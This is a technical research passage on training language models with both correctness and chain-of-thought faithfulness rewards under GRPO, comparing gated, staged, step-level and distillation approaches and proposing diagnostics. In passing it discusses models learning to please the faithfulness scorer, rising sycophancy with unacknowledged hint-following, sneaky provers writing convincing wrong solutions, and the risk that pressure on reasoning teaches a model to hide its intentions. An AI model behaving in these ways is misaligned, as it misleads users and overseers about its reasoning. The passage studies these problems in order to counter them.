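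CRoS effectively began as correctness training and introduced the faithfulness reward gradually, much as VERITAS did with an explicit schedule. This delay may have helped accuracy, so the gate's effect within each group may not fully explain CRoS's success. But the faithfulness reward might never take effect on a task that the model almost never solves. Verma warns of the same problem and suggests supervised training, partial credit or easier questions first.

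A more troubling loss is that a gated reward gives the model no reason to explain its mistakes faithfully. Reasoning that others can follow to the same wrong answer can help a reader find the error, and a doctor or an auditor may need the explanation most when the answer is wrong.

CRoS offers some evidence that rewarding faithfulness only on right answers also makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more faithful. Its hint test counts only cases where the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one that the hint suggested. In those cases, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint rose from 20.2% to 34.0% after training. When the text also had to name the source of the hint, the rate rose from 12.1% to 26.0%. Nobody has tested whether this extends to ordinary errors, such as a slip in arithmetic.

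The same model also became easier to mislead. Its sycophancy rate, measured with the same four kinds of hint, rose from 10.6% to 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after correctness-only training. If this rate is the share of questions where the model adopts the hinted answer, multiplying it by the share of unacknowledged hints gives a rough estimate of how often the model follows a hint without acknowledging it. That estimate rises from 8.5% to 14.4%. The model would therefore explain a larger share of its hint-driven mistakes but also make more unexplained ones.

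Yu, Chen and colleagues think that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more easily swayed by whatever enters that reasoning. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that their consistency reward made models rely too heavily on misleading text. If Yu, Chen and colleagues are right, removing the gate wouldn't solve the problem, because any reward that makes answers depend more on the written reasoning would have the same effect.

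## Does it help to train the two in sequence or by separate routes?

Weights, separate scaling and gates all leave GRPO with one number per rollout. A developer can instead keep the two signals apart, in three ways:

- train the model for one property first and for the other later
- send each signal to a different part of the output, such as the final answer or a single reasoning step
- give the two jobs to different models

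### What a change of order can fix

Training in stages keeps the reward with the wider spread from dominating the other. If one stage rewards only listener matches and the next rewards only correct answers, GRPO normalises each reward separately. The rewards also can't cancel within a group, because only one of them ranks the rollouts in each stage.

A conflict between gradients is harder to avoid. In the earlier two-parameter example, the correctness gradient was (2, 1) and the faithfulness gradient was (−3, 1). A step on faithfulness followed by a step on correctness moves the parameters by (−1, 2), just as a single step on the sum would. Correctness falls by 5 and then rises by 5. For small steps, the order makes no difference. It matters only if the first stage changes the model enough to alter what it learns in the second, or if the second stage uses a different training method. This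 conclusion follows from arithmetic, and no experiment has isolated the effect for correctness and faithfulness.

### REMUL's repair

Sivakumaran and colleagues did change the way they trained. Their first stage uses GRPO to train all of the model's weights on listener matches alone. The second stage is supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a given text instead of earning a score. The only text it has to reproduce is the final answer:

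> loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, given the question and the reasoning)

Chain-of-thought tokens don't count toward this loss. The second stage also freezes the original weights and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for five passes through the data. It then merges the adapter into the model.

These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Model and measure | Untrained | Listener stage only | Both stages |
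|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | |
| Accuracy | 51.3 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| Hint attribution | 65.9 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Truncation AOC | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.462 |
| Inserted-mistake AOC | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.728 |
| Readability | 93.2 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| **Phi-4-reasoning-plus** | | | |
| Accuracy | 51.5 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Hint attribution | 56.7 | 60.4 | 59.2 |

The second stage raised accuracy by 4.9 points for Qwen3 and 3.7 for Phi, but it reversed part of the faithfulness gain. Qwen3 kept about 60% of its improvement in hint attribution and truncation AOC, and about three quarters of its improvement on inserted mistakes. The joint run had kept almost none of these gains.

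The final model's AOC scores are also more convincing than the listener-only model's. The final model is more accurate than the untrained one, so low accuracy can't explain its scores.

The second stage can change the chain of thought even though the loss ignores it, because the merged adapter acts on every token the model writes. This stage can also teach the model to disregard its own conclusions, for example by training it to write the correct answer, C, after a chain of thought that concludes the answer is B. Sivakumaran and colleagues don't specify whether they removed such examples. The AOC results suggest that any damage was limited, but the researchers didn't directly check whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the answer.

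The repair clearly worked better than the joint run, but the comparison can't show why. The repair changed the order of the signals, replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training for correctness, restricted that training to answer tokens, moved it into an adapter, and added five passes through the data. The most useful additional run would apply the answer-token stage to the untrained model. If accuracy rose by the same five points, the listener stage would not explain the gain. A second GRPO stage with a correctness reward would test whether order alone is enough.

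### How robust the repair is

Sivakumaran and colleagues repeated the two-stage training of Qwen3 with different listeners:

| Listeners in the first stage | BBEH accuracy | BBEH hint attribution | ZebraLogicBench accuracy | ZebraLogicBench hint attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.3 | 56.7 | 32.6 | 67.3 |
| Three different models | 33.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 | 70.1 |
| Three copies of the starting model | 33.6 | 57.3 | 35.4 | 68.0 |
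| One model, picked at random | 29.2 | 56.1 | 32.0 | 68.5 |

They conclude that both the number and the variety of listeners matter. The evidence is stronger for number, because training with one listener left accuracy on ZebraLogicBench 3.7 points lower, about three times the difference typically due to chance. The evidence for variety is mainly a 2.1-point gap in hint attribution on the same benchmark, which is close to the difference expected by chance.

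The second stage was supposed to restore accuracy, but with a single listener it failed to lift the model above its untrained level after a poor first stage. With only one listener, each mistake shifts the reward by a third of its range instead of a ninth, so noise may have done lasting harm.

The training data also mattered. Training Qwen3 on 1,000 FOLIO questions instead of the BIG-Bench Hard ones brought accuracy on FOLIO's test questions to 83.0%, compared with 77.3%. But the truncation AOC rose only from 0.284 to 0.292, whereas the original data had raised it to 0.332. The same two stages in the same order can therefore produce a model that gains mostly in accuracy. Cutting the reasoning at sentence ends instead of line breaks hardly changed the results.

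The repaired model was also slightly more deferential. Qwen3 changed its answer to match a hint on 41.8% of questions, up from 38.6%. By the same rough estimate as for CRoS, the model silently followed a hint on 13.2% of questions both before and after training, because it mentioned hints more often but also followed them more often. The estimate is shaky because the paper describes the deference test in two ways, once as rebuttals on a set of mathematics problems and once as hints on the four benchmarks. In the main hint test, the number of changed answers barely rose, from 1,551 to 1,565 out of 3,831.

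The researchers also tried steering, which requires no training. It adds fixed vectors to the model's internal activations as it writes, one for correctness and one for mentioning hints. Steering raised Qwen3's truncation AOC to 0.457, nearly matching the repaired model's 0.462, but it helped less with accuracy (51.9%), hint attribution (67.2%) and inserted mistakes (0.713).

### Which property should come first?

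No published study seems to compare training for correctness first with training for faithfulness first, or to alternate between the two. The closest test is by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a search agent with the faithfulness reward either delayed or applied from the start, but both runs rewarded correctness throughout.

The delay traded some evidence use for accuracy, and the loss fell mostly on questions that need several searches:

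| Question set | Evidence use, correctness only | Delayed | Immediate | Accuracy, delayed | Accuracy, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (single fact) | 76.2 | 93.3 | 95.6 | 48.6 | 47.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.4 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 44.5 | 43.7 |
| 2Wiki | 34.9 | 35.4 | 59.5 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| MuSiQue | 44.2 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 17.4 |

On 2Wiki, delaying the reward barely improved evidence use, while applying it from the start improved evidence use by nearly 25 points at about the same accuracy. Perhaps the agent had already formed habits that the later reward was too weak to change. It may also have needed more training, since a delayed reward is at full weight for fewer updates.

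The evidence for putting faithfulness first comes from models that answer questions about images. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from a base model with the same training after supervised learning on 60,000 examples of faithful reasoning. Without the supervised stage, the reward rose slowly to a low, unsteady plateau. With it, the reward stayed low at first, then climbed sharply to a higher, steadier level, so a developer who stopped early would have picked the worse method. The comparison can't show that faithfulness made the difference, though, because any set of good worked examples might have helped.

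*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains in sequence with a different set of rewards. It teaches a model to answer, judge its own answer and then revise it. The first stage rewards the answer and the judgement, and masks the revision so that it doesn't affect the update. The second stage trains the revision. The stated reason for the split is that joint training entangles the learning signals. This order makes sense because revising is of little use until the model can tell when it is wrong, but correctness and faithfulness have no such obvious order.

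*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a run that first added a reward for using the right language, whether or not the answer was right, and later gated it so that only right answers received it. During the additive phase, wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward, and their language became nearly perfect while accuracy stayed low. Because both phases were part of one run, it doesn't show whether the additive start helped. For faithfulness, an additive start could at least provide a signal while the model still gets nearly every question wrong, which a gate alone can't do.

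If a model is trained for faithfulness first, the correctness stage may undo it. Training on correctness alone lowered faithfulness scores in REMUL, in the smallest model that *GRACE* tested and in the image models of Zhao and colleagues. These runs all started from models with no faithfulness training, so they don't show how quickly a model loses faithfulness it has just learned. REMUL's second stage used only a small adapter and a loss on a few tokens, but it still erased a quarter or more of the faithfulness gain. A full GRPO stage could well erase more. A developer could limit the loss by penalising drift from the faithful model, but that would also slow the gains in accuracy.

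### Credit for single steps

Two unrelated methods from February 2026, both called FaithRL, keep the signals apart within a rollout by giving each reasoning step its own credit. Both count a step as faithful if the supplied documents support it.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, let the outcome decide whether a rollout is good or bad, and let faithfulness decide which of its steps get the credit or the blame. A verifier checks each step against the documents needed for the answer. The update then multiplies the advantage by a weight:

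| Rollout | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Above the group average | 1 | α |
| At or below the group average | α | 1 |

The best results came with α set to 0. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in a good rollout and discourages only the unsupported steps in a bad one, so a supported step isn't penalized when the final answer is wrong.

Because the method multiplies by a faithfulness term instead of adding one, faithfulness can never turn a positive advantage negative. When every outcome in a group is the same, every advantage is zero, so faithfulness has no effect. Easy questions therefore can't fill the updates with faithfulness signals, as they could under REMUL's sum, but the model also learns nothing about faithfulness from those questions.

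Gui and colleagues also changed the outcome reward. Some of their questions lack a necessary document, so the right response is to decline. If the untrained model is right on 60% of questions and gives a false answer on 20%, a correct response earns 0.2, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a false answer costs 0.6. They tested each part separately on Qwen2.5-7B, and these are the averages over three question sets:

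| Training | Correct | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New outcome reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step weights only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The full method was about as accurate as correctness-only training, and the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Ordinary GRPO hardly changed that share. But using the step weights alone lowered accuracy by five points, so crediting steps separately doesn't guarantee that accuracy is maintained. The drop may occur because the weights discard much of the correctness signal, since a right answer reached through unsupported steps reinforces none of those steps. The method also requires knowing which documents each question needs, and it used 13.7% more GPU time.

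In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) reward sentences directly. If the answer is wrong, every token of the rollout gets −1. If the answer is right, it and each supported sentence get 1, while each unsupported sentence gets −1. A model could exploit this by writing true but useless sentences, so the researchers deduct points when a sentence nearly duplicates an earlier one.

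The method also gives the model a second attempt. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method cuts the text just before it and has the model continue from there. If the original rollout scores −1 and the new one scores 1, the opening they share gets the average, 0. From the point where they diverge, the original continuation gets −1 and the new one gets 1.

They tested three small models on five sets of questions with supporting text, and averaged the reinforcement learning results over five runs. Each cell gives the untrained model, ordinary GRPO and their method, in that order:

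| Model | Answer accuracy | Answers supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 44.9, 38.7, 62.3 | 66.2, 77.3, 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2, 63.7, 65.1 | 81.3, 80.0, 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3, 69.9, 73.7 | 90.1, 81.8, 91.5 |

The very large lead on the DeepSeek model is partly due to a weak comparison, since ordinary GRPO made that model less accurate than it was before training. The Qwen3 gains of 1.4 and 3.8 points over GRPO are a better guide to how much the method helps.

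The reasoning also improved, even when the answer was wrong. On one question set, the DeepSeek model's share of unsupported sentences, as rated by a judge not used in training, fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when its answers were right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when they were wrong. This partly addresses the concern that tying a reward to right answers leaves the reasoning behind wrong answers poor.

Most of the improvement came from the second attempts. Without them, but with the sentence rewards still in place, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's. So this result is better evidence for showing the model a corrected continuation than for scoring steps.

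Like other scores based on evidence, neither method tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Specialists that teach one model

Another approach is to train a separate specialist model for each reward and then use them all to teach a single model. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) did this for mathematics, though none of its rewards was for faithfulness. It put correctness first, then reasoning quality as rated by a judge model, then conciseness.

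After the student model writes a rollout, the specialist for the first goal the rollout misses corrects it. A wrong answer goes to the specialist in correct reasoning, and a right, well-reasoned answer that is longer than its group's average goes to the specialist in brevity. The student then adjusts its probabilities for every token towards the specialist's. Unlike with GRPO, the student still learns when every answer in a group is wrong.

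| Model | Accuracy | Share of the best specialist's gain in reasoning quality | Share of its gain in conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Specialist in correct reasoning | 74.4% | 100% | 39% |
| Gated reward, one run | about 73.4% | 40% | 49% |
| Separately normalised rewards, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0% | −2% | 91% |
| Student of both specialists | 74.5% | 103% | 47% |

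The student's accuracy is about one point higher than the gated run's, with a standard error of around half a point on each figure. Its advantage in reasoning quality is larger. But the student drew on specialists that had each trained for 300 steps, so its results depended on much more training than the gated run's.

The specialist's row is more informative about correctness and faithfulness. A single model had already improved on both correctness and reasoning quality when it served as the teacher for both. The method separated brevity from these two goals but did not need to separate the two from each other.

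With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and reasoning correctness but got slightly worse at checking its work and at reasoning efficiently. Strict priorities protect the top goals partly by neglecting the others. If a developer put correctness first and faithfulness last, training might neglect faithfulness too.

### A second model that writes the explanation

The last option is to stop asking one text to do both jobs. It grew out of earlier work on making solutions easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics through a game:

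1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right.
2. A larger prover learns to write right solutions that convince the verifier when told to be helpful, and wrong ones that convince it when told to be sneaky.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

When the researchers trained a prover on correctness alone, people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging its work. The game kept solutions as easy to judge as at the start and improved accuracy, but only to about 60%, compared with about 80% for correctness-only training. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

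Some of that lost accuracy may come from the reward, which gave −1 to any solution the verifier found less convincing than average, even a correct one. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, which Kirchner and colleagues suspect hurt the helpful role late in each round. They tried a gated version of the reward that put correctness first, but the game worked less well. The sneaky prover soon developed a distinct style, and they think the verifier learned to recognise that style instead of the errors.

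They also suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason without constraint and training another to turn its working into a readable proof. They argued for leaving the original reasoning alone partly for safety, since pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built this. They trained a solver on correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the accuracies were:

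- 9.6% for the base model
- 57.0% for the solver
- 56.9% for the solver with the translator
- 22.3% for a single model trained with the ordinary game

The tax disappeared, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The single model had no chain of thought before its proof, which Kim and Lee say could have been another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator could read a finished solution and only had to copy the answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so keeping the accuracy was nearly automatic. Kim and Lee describe the rewritten solutions as shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

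Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same answer as the solver. This is much weaker than faithfulness in a chain of thought, because the translator can replace the solver's method with a cleaner one or justify an answer that the solver guessed. Such a translation is fine for checking a proof, but someone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer would still have to read the solver's own chain of thought, which was trained only for correctness.

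## How can one tell which cause is at work in a training run?

A flat correctness curve can mean that the two rewards conflict, that one outweighs the other, that the run was too short, or that the faithfulness score is faulty. A developer needs comparison runs and a few extra logs to tell these causes apart. Some of the checks below come from published experiments, most of which used other rewards. Others follow from the arithmetic of GRPO, and nobody seems to have tried those on a faithfulness reward.

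### Which runs to compare

The basic comparison is between three runs that reward correctness only, faithfulness only, and both, with the same starting model, questions, group size and number of updates. Sivakumaran and colleagues plotted all three, which makes their result more informative than most. If the correctness-only run is flat too, the faithfulness reward isn't the problem. When the solve rate is flat but the reward isn't zero, Verma advises first checking whether the model can solve the task at all.

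A developer can test for ordinary slowness by checking when the joint run catches up with a correctness-only run. If the two rewards are unrelated and have equal spread, correctness should improve at about 0.71 of its usual speed, so the joint run should need about 83 updates to match 59 correctness-only updates. If it catches up at about that point, the developer has no need to suspect a conflict between the rewards. This prediction comes from arithmetic alone, and REMUL's joint run stopped too early to test it.

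All of these comparisons need repeated runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions. If the same ratio held for REMUL's runs, the typical chance difference on ZebraLogicBench would be about two points instead of a little over one.

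The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much runs of the same recipe vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is:

> seeds per reward ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 seeds per reward, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 100. Few developers can do 100 runs per reward, but a larger test can reduce the number sharply by lowering the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives less than one seed per reward for detecting the 4.8-point gap on ZebraLogicBench, so three would be plenty. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code under three settings, and three seeds were enough. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.5 points for a 32B model and about 0.7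 to 1.0 for a 7B model, smaller than the differences between settings.

### A second reward made of noise

To tell conflict from dilution, a developer can repeat the joint run but shuffle the faithfulness scores among the rollouts of each group before adding them to the correctness scores. The shuffled scores have the same spread but, on average, no link to correctness.

If correctness improves as slowly in this control as in the joint run, the spread of the faithfulness scores is enough to explain the slowdown. If the joint run is clearly slower than the control, something about the faithfulness reward itself is slowing improvement in correctness. A faster joint run suggests that the two rewards help each other.

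No published faithfulness experiment seems to include this control, but one in software engineering does. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. They adjusted the reward of each failed attempt by up to 0.15, based on how the model itself ranked the debugging in that attempt against other failed attempts. The trained model solved 33.2% of test problems, compared with 31.0% without the adjustment and 30.9% with random adjustments in the same range. So the gain came from the rankings and not from extra variation in the reward, although each figure appears to come from one training run.

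Their random adjustments were too small to make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one, so they couldn't have caused a stall like REMUL's. A reward with a larger spread should slow progress more. By the earlier formula, random scores with three times the spread of the correctness scores would cut progress on correctness per update to about a third of what it would be without them.

The size of the updates won't reveal the problem, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which can make the advantages from noise as large as those from a real signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the correctness reward with a coin flip for each response. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 then give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, just as they would if the rewards were real, but the signs are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

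Shuffling the faithfulness scores is an imperfect control because shuffled scores push the model in a different direction at each update, and much of that averages out over a run. A real faithfulness reward pushes the same way at every update, so it can change the model's habits. If the joint run is slower than the control but the two rewards are uncorrelated within groups, the cause is probably those changed habits rather than cancellation between the rewards.

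### What to log in each group

The most direct check is to log the average advantage of the right rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, which takes one line of code. In a group of five with two right answers, correctness-only training gives a gap of 2.04. If the gap in the joint run is close to zero, the update isn't favouring right answers, whatever the cause. This check follows from how GRPO works.

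The within-group correlation of the two rewards helps explain a small gap, but a single group gives only a rough estimate. With five rollouts and two unrelated rewards, the measured correlation is typically about 0.5 away from the true value of zero. Averaging over 26 groups reduces the typical error to about 0.1.

If every rollout in a group has the same correctness score, the correlation between the two rewards is undefined. Hu and colleagues set it to zero in their training method, which is reasonable there. In a diagnostic log, though, a zero could then mean either that the rewards are unrelated or that one of them doesn't vary. It's better to count separately the groups where both rewards vary, only correctness varies, only faithfulness varies, or neither varies.

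A developer should count the mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, instead of estimating their number from average accuracy. If the model's success rate is 50% on every question, 94% of five-rollout groups are mixed. But if it always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, average accuracy is also 50% and no group is mixed.

A cruder check is to count the rollouts labelled as conflicting because their two advantages have opposite signs, as Liu, Liu and colleagues do. Xu and colleagues found that replacing the other rollouts in a group changed 5% to 6% of these labels, even in groups of 64. About a quarter of the rollouts labelled as conflicting had made exactly the right tool calls. A high count is therefore a reason to look at the correlation, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

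### The angle between the gradients

Rewards that agree within groups can still have conflicting gradients. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which concerns robot control, proves when agreement is strong enough to rule this out for a single choice among options:

> correlation ≥ (κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on the model's current probabilities. If κ is 3, the correlation must be at least 0.5 to guarantee that the gradients don't conflict, so logging correlations can't replace logging gradients.

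A cosine near zero is hard to interpret, partly because small batches make gradients noisy. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the expected cosine between a measured gradient and the true one is roughly proportional to √(*B*/ν) when the batch size *B* is much smaller than the noise scale ν. If ν is ten times *B* and there is no other error, that cosine is about 0.32. If the true gradients of two rewards have a cosine of −0.7, the gradients measured on separate batches would then have a cosine of about 0.32 × 0.32 × (−0.7), or −0.07.

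A developer can correct for this noise by measuring each reward's gradient twice, on separate rollouts. In the example, two measurements for the same reward would have a cosine of about 0.1, and dividing the measured −0.07 by 0.1 recovers the true −0.7. This correction is standard for noisy measurements, but none of the studies of gradient conflict described earlier reports using it. Tool calls and reasoning could therefore conflict even though Du and colleagues found near-zero cosines between them.

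A cosine near zero between the gradients of the two rewards could be normal. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that in supervised training, gradients for different tasks point in similar directions because they share a large common component. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so that component cancels and the cosine falls towards zero. The argument is about different tasks and depends on an added assumption about the gradients, but if it also holds for these two rewards, only a cosine that stays negative after correction is good evidence of conflict.

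Measuring conflicts only in the first few updates can miss those that appear later. In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs of Fang and colleagues, no conflicts occurred with the plain sum, but some occurred late in training with their own method.

### Whether the reasoning became more faithful

If the faithfulness reward rises, the developer still has to check that the model became more faithful and didn't just learn to please the scorer. The simplest check is a second scorer that played no part in training. *GRACE* used a Qwen judge, which had also helped label the training data, and a separate Gemma judge. These are the gains in supported steps from the joint reward over correctness-only training, in percentage points:

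| Model | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The gain was smaller every time with the Gemma judge, as one would expect if the models had partly learned the Qwen judge's preferences. But most of the gain remained, so the improvement in faithfulness, as *GRACE* defines it, looks real.

Testing for a different property is a stronger check than adding a second judge. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, for example, could reward sufficiency and test causal importance, or the reverse. The test also has to work when the model is confident. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found that measures based on shifts in the answer's probabilities become less reliable once a well-trained model is nearly certain of its answer.

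### Why2Speak: a bonus with no measurable benefit

In *Why2Speak*, published in August 2026, Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points in their data. They used GRPO with groups of eight and this reward:

> reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

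Dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A right decision therefore earns 1 or 1.3, and a wrong one earns nothing. The main score is macro-F1, which weights performance on speaking and silence equally.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Moments to speak that it missed | Interruptions when silence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.536 | 57.9% | 23.2% |
| Correctness only | 0.520 | 39.5% | 32.9% |
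| With faithfulness bonus | 0.549 | 47.4% | 25.4% |

These rates imply that the model should have spoken on only 38 of the 400 test items. The untrained model identified 16 of them, the correctness-only model 23, and the model with the bonus 20. A model that never spoke would score about 0.48, and none of the three scores far above that.

The 0.549 score came from a version of the bonus that compared the decision with one made after no reasoning. A second version, which cut the reasoning off partway through, scored 0.500. With only one run of each, the bonus could appear to produce a small gain or a small loss.

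The repeated runs mentioned earlier used the second version of the bonus. Their scores for dependence on the content of the reasoning were:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With faithfulness bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, while the correctness-only runs span 0.18. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 23 runs per reward, according to the seed formula. The untrained model scored +0.126, higher than all six trained models, so there is no sign that the bonus raised dependence above its starting level.

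Ordinary significance tests would have hidden the problem. The −0.070 and +0.110 runs used the same reward, yet when each was tested across its own examples, the p-values were 0.0015 and 0.00000025. Such a test shows that one trained model differs from zero, but not that its reward caused the difference. Mendi and Bent also attribute the macro-F1 differences to seed variation, although their appendix gives figures by seed only for dependence. The test set has 38 moments to speak, too few to support strong conclusions about those differences anyway.

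The reward itself was faulty. When Mendi and Bent cut the untrained model's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions changed, and when they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The difference is the +0.126 above. Without its reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so any disruption pushes it towards speaking. The bonus therefore partly measured whether reasoning text was present.

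The first version of the bonus also mostly cancels out under GRPO if removing all the reasoning makes the model speak almost every time. Nearly every correct silence then earns 1.3, and nearly every correct decision to speak earns 1. All the rollouts in a group share one correct decision, so the correct ones nearly all earn the same reward. GRPO gives rewards of 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0 the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. Logging how often the bonus varied among correct rollouts in the same group would have revealed this.

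Unanimous groups were also common. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the rollouts earned the same reward, and in some of these groups every rollout made the same wrong decision. Mendi and Bent raised the sampling temperature, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 updates instead of 150. This cut the share of unanimous groups to about 3 in 16, but macro-F1 levelled off at about the same value. Restoring most of the missing signal therefore didn't help. The remaining unanimous groups may have contained the errors that mattered most, or the model may have had little more to learn from this reward.

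### Signs, causes and remedies

| Observed sign | Likely cause | Remedy it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correctness-only run is flat too | Questions far too easy or too hard | Different questions, or supervised examples first | Published advice from Verma |
| The joint run reaches the same correctness about 1.4 times later | Ordinary sharing of the update | Longer training | Arithmetic |
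| The joint run and the random control are equally slow, well below 0.71 of normal speed | Faithfulness scores spread too widely | Lower weight or separate normalisation | Arithmetic, with published support from translation rewards |
| The joint run is slower than the control, and the rewards correlate negatively within groups | The rewards rank rollouts in opposite orders | Gated reward | Arithmetic |
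| Faithfulness varies in many more groups than correctness | Unanimous answers leave faithfulness in charge | Better-matched questions, or separate normalisation with a low faithfulness weight | Arithmetic |
| Correlation isn't negative, but the corrected gradient cosine is | The rewards favour different habits | Gradient surgery or a separate training route | Published for other rewards |
| Total reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | Good behaviour is easier to learn than right answers | Gated reward | Published for Verma's search agent |
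| The trained faithfulness score rises but other faithfulness tests don't | Faulty faithfulness reward | A better reward, before any change to the algorithm | Published for faithfulness, in REMUL's hint-trained model |
| The effect changes sign between seeds | Noise | More seeds or a larger test | Published for faithfulness, in *Why2Speak* |

REMUL's published curves rule out only the first row, because its correctness-only run did improve.

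An invented group of five answers, scored with REMUL's printed weights, illustrates the fourth row. The two right answers have 5 and 6 listener matches, and the three wrong answers have 7, 8 and 9. The correctness and match rewards have similar standard deviations, 1.47 and 1.41, but their correlation is −0.87. The right answers total 8 and 9, and the wrong ones total 7, 8 and 9. The gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is 0.67, compared with 2.04 if only correctness were rewarded.

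If every group looked like this, the correctness progress from 59 updates would be worth:

| Training | Correlation of correctness with the advantage | Equivalent correctness-only updates |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | 0.33 | 19 |
| Random control, averaged over all possible shuffles | 0.70 | 41 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.26 | 15 |
| Gated reward | 0.997 | 59 |

The control is more than twice as fast as the joint run, so the spread of the scores can't explain most of the slowdown. Separate normalisation makes matters slightly worse, because the spreads were already almost equal. The gate restores nearly all of the correctness signal and still gives a larger advantage to the right answer that listeners follow more easily (1.34, compared with 1.10 for the other right answer).
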